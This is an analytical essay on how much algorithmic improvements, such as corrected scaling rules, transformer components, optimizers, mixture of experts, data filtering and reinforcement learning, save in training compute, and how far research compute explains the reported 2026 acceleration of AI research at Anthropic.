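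Warmup is the early part of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was at least as long as the entire best run. Small models therefore needed extra text to finish warmup, so at small compute budgets the best split appeared to be a smaller model and more text than it should have been. Each training step also processed about half a million tokens, so small models got only a few hundred steps.

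Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the discrepancy on the schedule by which Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the schedule changed the exponent by only 0.03, and they recovered the new rule without lowering the learning rate at all. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule made little difference. They agree with Porian and colleagues that the miscounting mattered most, but they did not identify the problem with the warmup.

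### Whether anyone could have noticed at small scale

A researcher who compared the two rules on small models would have learned very little, because poorly chosen training settings would easily hide the difference. The 2020 rule raises the loss by only about 0.02 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 0.03 at 10²⁰, according to the published formula. At the small end of their experiments, Porian and colleagues lowered the loss by up to 0.5 just by shortening the warmup, and by up to another 0.5 by tuning the other settings.

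A small experiment could have shown that the exponent was wrong, even though correcting it gained very little at that scale. Porian's team found the right exponent using models of at most 901 million parameters. Each version of its experiment took between 1.5 × 10²⁰ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at most about one two-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Pearce and Song needed far less. Both teams had the advantage of knowing what answer to expect. Porian's team even tuned its settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, though it argues that this made little difference.

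The 2020 paper also contained warnings. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their scaling laws would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which is close to Gopher's budget of about 6 × 10²³. At that point, compute-efficient training would use too little data to reach the predicted loss. They concluded that the laws must break down by then, and speculated that models might by that stage have learned everything reliable that can be learned from text. They also noted that Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of their own result.

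These findings suggest that discovering this improvement depended more on careful measurement than on enormous compute. Large runs helped because miscounting and bad settings matter less as models grow. Most of Hoffmann's models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

### Whether correcting a mistake is a new idea

A corrected mistake counts toward the compute-equivalent gain like any other improvement, and finding the new rule took research. Glorot and Bengio's rule for setting starting weights likewise replaced a common one that worked badly.

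The argument against counting the correction as progress is that the gain depends entirely on how wrong the old rule was. A developer who had never read the 2020 paper, and had tried a few model sizes at several budgets, might have had nothing to gain. If Kaplan's team had recommended an exponent of 0.9, the later correction would have looked like a bigger advance, although developers would have ended up with the same models. It seems fair to count the correction as progress over what developers were doing, but it is a poor guide to future progress, because people can correct a given mistake only once.

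The actual gain depends on how many developers followed the 2020 rule. Porian and colleagues say it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, while Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is unknown for many models. The sizes of three well-known models, listed by Hoffmann's team, suggest developers followed the rule only loosely. The last three columns below are calculated from the formulas above.

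| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Parameters by the 2020 rule (billions) | Gain from the best split, published constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 510 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 720 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 1,100 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

All three had too many parameters for their compute budgets, but far fewer than the rule would have given them. If their developers had followed the rule exactly, the gain from the best split would have been between 11 and 17 with the published constants. The historical saving was probably much smaller, then, than the closed formula implies for such large budgets.

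Many developers now deliberately train smaller models on more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but doesn't include the cost of running the finished model. That cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model. By the refitted formula, a model a quarter of the size that gives the lowest loss wastes nearly half of its training compute, but costs about a quarter as much to run. A measure based on training compute alone would count that choice as a loss of efficiency, even if it saves the company money overall.

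## Which other improvements grow, hold steady or shrink with scale

The transformer and the better split between model size and data both save more compute at larger scale, but not all other improvements do. The transformer's newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every size tested so far. As compute grows, mixture-of-experts networks save somewhat more, while filtering the training text saves less and can eventually harm performance. Researchers disagree about how the savings from new optimizers change with scale, and nobody has measured this well for reinforcement learning.

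### Newer parts of the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues replaced parts of a modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, to measure each part's effect. The transformer had 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

| Part | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function applied by each unit | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
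| Encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Step that keeps signals at a steady size | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Formula for that step | Layernorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

No single gain reaches a factor of 2, and the gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains for everything except the optimizer gives 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all these parts together, the difference was a factor of 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Removing one part from a finished design can therefore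 cause a loss larger than the gain that part brought when it was new.

The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence, because it includes the same parts and falls short by nearly the same factor. The estimated size of the overlap also depends on the method. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give 1.33, while individual training runs give 2.7, much closer to 3.55. The overlap is probably real but could be modest.

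The older and newer transformers have nearly parallel scaling laws, so Gundlach and colleagues infer that none of these parts changes the slope much by itself. They could be wrong if one part helps more at large scale, another helps less, and the two effects cancel out. The exponents also differ slightly. Extending that difference from 10¹⁶ to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would roughly double the combined gain, but the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows far more.

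The optimizer is the rule that turns learning signals into changes in the parameters. SGD, the simplest, moves every parameter in proportion to its signal, while AdamW adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes with both and found little difference in slope. But SGD was less stable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale up with more than 128 sequences, or about 16,000 tokens, per step. Large language models typically learn from millions of tokens per step so that many chips can work in parallel. AdamW may therefore matter more than its gain of 1.67 suggests, by making large runs practical.

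### Optimizers that may or may not keep their advantage

Newer optimizers such as Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's weights as a matrix and adjust them together. Papers introducing new optimizers often report training speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast on a small model.

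No alternative had a gain above 1.4 over a well-tuned AdamW. The best gains fell from about 1.4 for the smallest models to 1.1 for the largest, and a fitted scaling law predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But at a given model size, the best gains rose with the amount of training text. A single curve of gain against compute would hide these opposite trends.

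In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a gain of about 1.4 between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They argue that gains shrink when researchers choose poor settings for the larger models. The best learning rate and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) change as a network gets wider, and the right adjustment differs between optimizers. When Qiu and colleagues adjusted Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

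Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer at several smaller sizes and fitted curves to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters. But they report checking the prediction with a full search at that size only for AdamW. If the prediction was worse for Muon than for AdamW, they understated Muon's gain.

The dispute is about very small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. By the same rule, the difference between gains of 1.1 and 1.4 corresponds to a difference of about 1.2% in loss, which slightly worse tuning could easily cause. Before either study appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but not how much compute it saves.

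### Mixture of experts

An ordinary transformer passes every token through every layer in full. A mixture of experts replaces some layers with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without doing more computation per token.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for this design, based on earlier comparisons. Two larger studies found bigger gains that grow with compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that an ordinary transformer needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and over 40 times as much beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models at the Chinese technology company Ant Group and estimated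 a gain of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token.

The two studies disagree more about the size of the gain than about how fast it grows. The figures from Krajewski and colleagues imply that the gain rises by about 15% for every tenfold increase in compute. The formula fitted by Tian and colleagues implies about 26%, with the gain rising from roughly 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 7.2 at 10²². The gain from mixture of experts therefore grows with scale, but much more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM, which roughly doubles or more with each tenfold increase. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents.

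Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons for their lower estimate. Their basic design used one in 32 of its experts for each token, while the earlier study's used the equivalent of one in 64, and using a smaller share raises the gain. They also tuned the training settings for each compute budget, whereas the earlier study used the same settings throughout, which may have made the comparison unfair. The size of the experts also differed between the two studies.

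The estimates of 20 and 40 are also extrapolated beyond the experiments behind them. The published model sizes imply that the largest run by Krajewski and colleagues used at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also put the irreducible loss at 0.47, far below other estimates for web text, which is a reason to distrust their curves at 10²⁵ FLOP.

To test their prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and an ordinary transformer with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. The mixture of experts had an average test score of 45.5, against 44.0 for the ordinary model, which had used seven times as much compute. But on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the mixture of experts scored 35.7 and the ordinary model 48.0, so the gain depends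 on the test. Because both models trained on the same text, neither was the best size for its compute, and comparing the best model of each kind could give a different ratio.

Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of a mixture of experts disappears in large models. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this leaves large models undertrained, and Tian and colleagues add that undertraining hurts a mixture of experts more, because it needs more text for the same compute. When the amount of text grows with the compute, the advantage grows too. The same design can therefore look better or worse with scale, depending on what an experiment holds fixed.

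The lower figure of 2 may be reasonable for older models. Tian and colleagues found that adding experts, up to 256, kept lowering the loss while the computation per token stayed the same, so later designs with more experts should gain more. Gundlach and colleagues studied progress only up to 2023 and did not account for newer ways of choosing the number of experts. Using 7 instead of 2 would have raised their total gain from 3,360 to about 12,000, nearly all of it from scale-dependent changes. But that would credit the models of 2023 with designs that mostly came later.

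All these figures count only operations, but a mixture of experts must still keep all its parameters in memory, and routing takes time. In one test by Krajewski and colleagues, splitting the experts into smaller and smaller pieces eventually slowed training more than it helped.

### Filtering the training text

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually discard most of the archive, including pages in languages they aren't targeting, repetitive pages and pages that a classifier rates as low quality.

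Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and about half of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as needed, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text.

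The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six with little compute and the best with the most compute. This reversal required both large models and long training. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text, but in four of the five comparisons a model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of doing so, even after training on 100 billion tokens.

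Filtering helps when there is only enough compute to train a model on part of the available text, because the filter picks out the best part. When there is enough compute to train on all the text several times, repeating a small, clean collection helps less than adding new text, even if the new text is poor. The filter's compute-equivalent gain falls to 1 at the point where filtered and unfiltered text give the same loss for the same compute. With enough additional compute, training on the unfiltered text reaches a lower loss than the filtered text can reach with any amount of compute.

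Large models can tolerate very poor training text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with shuffled words to the training data, and a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. They suggest that shuffled text still shows which words occur together. They expect false statements to do more harm, but a brief search of Common Crawl found few documents that contradicted the correct answers to test questions.

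The more text is available, the more compute it takes to reach the crossing point. For a model with a billion parameters, training on unfiltered text overtook training on text from one widely used filter, RefinedWeb, after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues projected that the crossing for an archive of 240 trillion tokens would come at about 10³⁰ FLOP, while they estimated that the largest training runs then known used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The projection is very uncertain because it covers 24,000 times as much text as their largest sample, but it is no reason for developers to stop filtering now.

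The small samples are a measured example of the reversal Sutton described, in which a general method overtakes one built on human judgement. But filtering became the worse method because text had become scarce relative to compute, so a developer with an unlimited supply of good text would not need to add bad text.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Patel and Han compared progress in data with progress in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a language model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and was filtered by a classifier.

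They combined the recipes and collections at training budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

The compute gains from the two kinds of improvement overlapped considerably, as they did in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Changing both together gave a measured gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The two kinds seemed more independent in their effects on scores, where adding one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each collection explained 88% of the variance. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, effects that add in this way should correspond to compute gains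 that multiply. But the 88% figure is a rough guide, because it comes from a lower budget with only one training run for each combination.

Patel and Han warned that the balance could differ at larger scale. A small model has little spare capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one can still learn from good text when poor text is mixed in. The results of Mohri and colleagues support this. Newer recipes may also help more at scale, where stable training is harder. Both effects would make the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 overstate the importance of data in frontier models, the largest of which use tens of millions of times as much compute.

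The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal documents, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests mostly use ordinary English prose. The collections might have ranked differently on programming tests. The experiment is good evidence that better data greatly improved small models on the kind of tests they used, but it cannot show how either gain changes between 10¹⁹ FLOP and the frontier.

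### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time comparing recipes for this stage. A success rate cannot rise above 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

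R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. B sets the steepness, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement.

Some recipes had higher ceilings than others, while many details mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. If two recipes differ only in C_mid, the compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of their C_mid values and stays the same at every scale. If one recipe has a higher ceiling, its gain grows without limit as its performance approaches the weaker recipe's ceiling. Above that ceiling, the weaker recipe can't catch up with any amount of compute.

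But these curves measure only the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A comparison with the transformer or a mixture of experts would require knowing how the gain changes with the compute used to train the original model. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the move to models that reason at length was comparable to a tenfold increase in the original training compute, but they give a single value rather than a curve.

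Forethought gives reasons to expect the gain from reinforcement learning to grow with scale. A model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. The effect would be hard to measure because reinforcement learning comes after many other choices about data and training. It may also help most on tasks unlike those used in training, and Forethought knows of no clear public way to measure that.

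## How much compute it takes to discover an algorithmic improvement

Discovering an algorithmic improvement also takes compute, because researchers find improvements by experiment. They train one model with a change and one without it, compare the results, and often repeat the comparison at other model sizes. A laboratory with few chips can still discover good algorithms if these experiments take little compute. If they take a lot, growth in compute is partly responsible even for improvements that help equally at every scale.

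### The compute behind 36 improvements

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that developers used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list includes improvements inherited from earlier versions of both models but excludes improvements to later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning.

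For each improvement, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. Barnett also recorded the hardware's capacity, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Improvement | Published | Total operations (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | 2016 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
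| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, which spreads training over many chips | 2020 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

The transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A single H100, a chip that many AI companies have used since 2023, has a peak speed of about 1,000 TFLOP/s. At that speed, it could repeat all the training in their paper in about eleven hours.

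Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers don't need to train a whole model to check that the result is unchanged. Researchers may still need a lot of hardware, since a method for using many chips together has to be tested on many chips.

Among the other improvements, compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Cheaper chips explain only part of this, because performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year. The compute used to train notable models grew faster, at 4.2-fold a year by the figure Gundlach and colleagues use, so experiments became larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to the models they were supposed to improve.

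Barnett then considered what would have happened if governments had capped researchers' compute. Either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 or a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out about half of the 36 improvements. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But a fixed cap would have more effect over time. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical new improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop.

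These estimates leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an improvement holds up at scale, so the true amounts of compute were larger. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to limit how much they use, and may have used far more than they needed. For example, Porian's team, with the benefit of hindsight, needed far less compute than Hoffmann's to find much the same way of dividing compute between model size and data.

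Barnett's finding about caps also gives every improvement equal weight, though half of the improvements could account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it. The transformer probably brought the largest gain and took among the least compute to develop, so a cap that ruled out half of the improvements could have left most of the progress intact. Limiting both operations and hardware would exclude more improvements than either limit alone. ZeRO, for example, would have stayed within any limit on operations but needed hardware equivalent to 50 H100s.

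DeepSeek worked under American restrictions on chip exports, and it developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites the model as evidence that such restrictions cannot completely stop progress. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million for Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. But DeepSeek's head said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

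### Advances that seem to need large experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago, classes the transformer and mixture of experts as compute-dependent, meaning that most of their benefit appears at large scale. It classes layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent. In an article for Epoch AI, team member Henry Josephson made the stronger claim that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the biggest advances.

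The team estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results that its inventors published in 2017. The smaller of two transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about a 23-fold gain. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed similarly to a system that used 1.2 × 10²¹, about a 52-fold gain. The team therefore put the gain at 20- to 50-fold.

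The higher figure probably overstates the transformer's gain, because the system it matched was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained models. Training one large model might have made better use of the same compute. The estimate also fits poorly with the claim that the transformer needed large experiments, since a gain of more than 20 at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would have been hard to miss, even for a team with a single machine.

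The team also ran its own tests on small versions of GPT-2. In a model with about 165 million parameters, the three compute-independent changes together gave a gain of about 3.5. The team found no training gain from multi-query attention, which it classes as compute-dependent. Attention normally uses several parallel units, called heads, each with its own record of earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, the heads share one record, so the model needs less memory when it generates text.

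A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that this was the only compute-dependent advance in the experiments, and that it is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, not to lower its training loss. The critic argued that the test therefore measured the wrong thing, and that a developer can calculate the memory savings for a large model with simple arithmetic, without training one. The critic added that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about ten million times less than the largest training runs. Barnett's total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the transformer supports this.

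The paper largely concedes the point about discovery, since under its definition researchers may first find a compute-dependent advance in small experiments. In its tests at two model sizes, compute-dependent changes harmed the smaller model but left the larger one about as good as the baseline. This fits a gain that rises with scale, but the gain never went above 1, and the objection that training loss is the wrong measure of multi-query attention still applies. The experiments by Gundlach's team are better evidence of such a gain, but they don't imply that discovering the transformer required a large experiment.

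### Recognising a good idea at small scale

Large experiments could still make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought points out that a new method has to compete with a carefully tuned old one. If the gain grows with compute, even a poor version of the new method will outperform the old one given enough compute. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a badly built one might then be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, but the improvement would still be obvious. Larger compute budgets would therefore reduce the need for "research taste", or judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

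The scaling laws fitted by Gundlach's team give a rough idea of how this might work. Suppose a crude transformer wastes nine tenths of its compute, which divides its gain by ten. Its gain over an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP then falls from 7 to 0.7, so it looks like a failure. If the LSTM is trained with 10²⁰ FLOP instead, the gain falls from 94 to about 9, which is still large.

But researchers observe loss directly and have to calculate the gain in compute. By the same fits, the difference in loss between a well-built transformer and an LSTM with equal compute is 0.56 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 0.62 at 10²⁰ and 0.55 at 1.3 × 10²². The difference is no easier to see at large scale, although it corresponds to a much larger gain in compute. Large experiments help in this example because a poor implementation does less harm at scale. Wasting nine tenths of the compute raises the transformer's loss by 0.67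 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is more than its advantage over the LSTM, but by only 0.28 at 10²⁰, which is less than its advantage. If a poor implementation raised the loss by the same amount at every scale, larger experiments would not make it easier to see that the transformer is better.

The division of compute between model size and data better supports Forethought's argument. Following the 2020 rule adds about 0.02 to the loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which tuning errors could easily hide, but about 0.1 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

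The LessWrong critic answers that small experiments can reveal an improvement even if it works less well at small scale, as long as they can predict how well it will work at large scale. Researchers can train models with the old and new methods at several small sizes and compare how quickly each method's results improve with scale. This lets them identify a promising method before it saves any compute. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

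GPT-4 only partly supports this, because predicting how one recipe will scale is easier than predicting the difference between two. Wen's and Qiu's teams reached opposite conclusions about whether Muon keeps its advantage, and Kaplan's team got the wrong rule from its small models. But a developer only has to know which method will be better, not by how much. In the experiments by Gundlach's team, the transformer stayed ahead under every plausible change to the slopes. So small experiments are probably good enough to find large differences in slope, but developers may need larger experiments to confirm improvements of 10 or 20%.

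Tom Davidson of Forethought had also argued that researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson replied in the article for Epoch AI that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s have over a thousand times the capacity of the machine that trained the first transformers. This is a good reason to think that large laboratories have an advantage in research, but it doesn't show that they need all that hardware to find new ideas.

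### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from research compute

In November 2026, a dispute began over how much compute had contributed to faster research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up its work. Lorica summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

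The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts.

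Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. Ruling out training compute still leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli takes a simple model of research from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work done by AI. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold speed-up of labour would mean that AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and meetings.

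Suppose AI makes labour K times more productive. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by K^0.55, so doubling the pace requires a K of about 3.5. But researchers who produce ideas faster also have more use for compute to test them. In the model, the progress gained from one more unit of compute is proportional to

(labour / research compute)^0.55.

When a company's research labour grows K-fold, extra research compute becomes more valuable, and its value returns to the old level only after research compute has also grown K-fold. If the price of compute hasn't changed, the company should therefore buy K times as much. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, so doubling the pace requires only twice the labour and twice the research compute.

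On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of this speed-up and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% is still attributed to whatever other causes METR had in mind.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same as before. Anthropic may have to pay more for chips when it wants them quickly, or take them from paying customers. If the cost of each extra unit rises as the company uses more, it will increase compute by less than K. The table shows the model's results in that case.

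| Cost of an extra unit of compute after each doubling | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times as high | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as high | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |

A 15% cost increase with each doubling is enough to raise AI's share to half. Tadepalli's more general point, that research compute may deserve substantial credit, still holds if the increases are much larger.

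The exponents are also assumptions. Cotra treats labour and compute as about equally important, which would lower AI's share slightly. The formula also lets labour make up for any shortage of compute, but researchers with no chips can't test anything, however quickly they work.

The dispute also depends on whether Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before. Growth at the usual rate already contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so it can't explain a speed-up. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, so it is a poor measure of the compute used for experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the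 company allocates its compute. A series of such snapshots from before and during the speed-up would be much better evidence.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right if they are counting different things. If Anthropic used more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would not have used the extra compute. One could then credit AI with the whole combined effect of AI and the extra compute. This is an example of the wider problem of dividing credit between inputs that depend on each other.

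How much compute it takes to discover an algorithmic improvement affects how much AI must have sped up researchers' work if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Cotra notes that capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI. If labour and research compute have equal exponents and there is no extra research compute, labour must speed up by the square of this range, or 4 to 9 times. If research compute grew in proportion to labour, a labour speed-up of 2 to 3 times would be enough.

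Cotra thinks the true labour speed-up may be about 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12. If the staff are right, research compute probably did not keep up with labour. In Tadepalli's model, progress would have been about 12 times faster if it had, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. High estimates of the labour speed-up therefore support giving AI more of the credit, but they rest on informal self-reports, and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

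*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's findings as evidence against the most extreme compute-bottleneck view, that extra labour barely helps unless training compute also grows faster. The findings don't rule out compute becoming a limit at several times the present pace. Davidson adds that experiment compute may also have grown faster, and that the findings don't show whether algorithms would keep improving without larger training runs. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

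Tadepalli concludes that the case for regulating research compute is stronger than METR's figure suggests. By the same formula, cutting research compute to a fifth with labour unchanged would roughly halve the rate of software progress. Barnett's catalogue can't be used to test that prediction, because it records how much compute successful projects used, not how many more ideas researchers could have tried with a larger budget.

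## Whether credit can be divided between compute and ideas

When AI makes researchers faster and their company buys more chips as a result, METR and Tadepalli can each defend a different way of dividing the credit. Geneticists have long had the same problem with genes and environment. Lewontin (2006) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, that when causes interact, nobody can say how much each contributed to the result. His argument applies to compute and algorithms with little change.

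### Causes that add and causes that interact

Lewontin's example is two people building a brick wall. If one lays 300 bricks and the other lays 200, they built 60% and 40% of the wall, no matter who started. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010), an essay from 1988, begins with a case in which credit can be divided between two causes. Physicists can say whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add.

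Compute and algorithms don't lower a model's loss independently of each other. An algorithm that is never run doesn't lower the loss, and neither do 10²² operations with no algorithm to direct them. So it makes no sense to ask what share of a finished model's ability came from compute. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) says it is widely accepted that a single organism's traits can't be divided this way between genes and environment.

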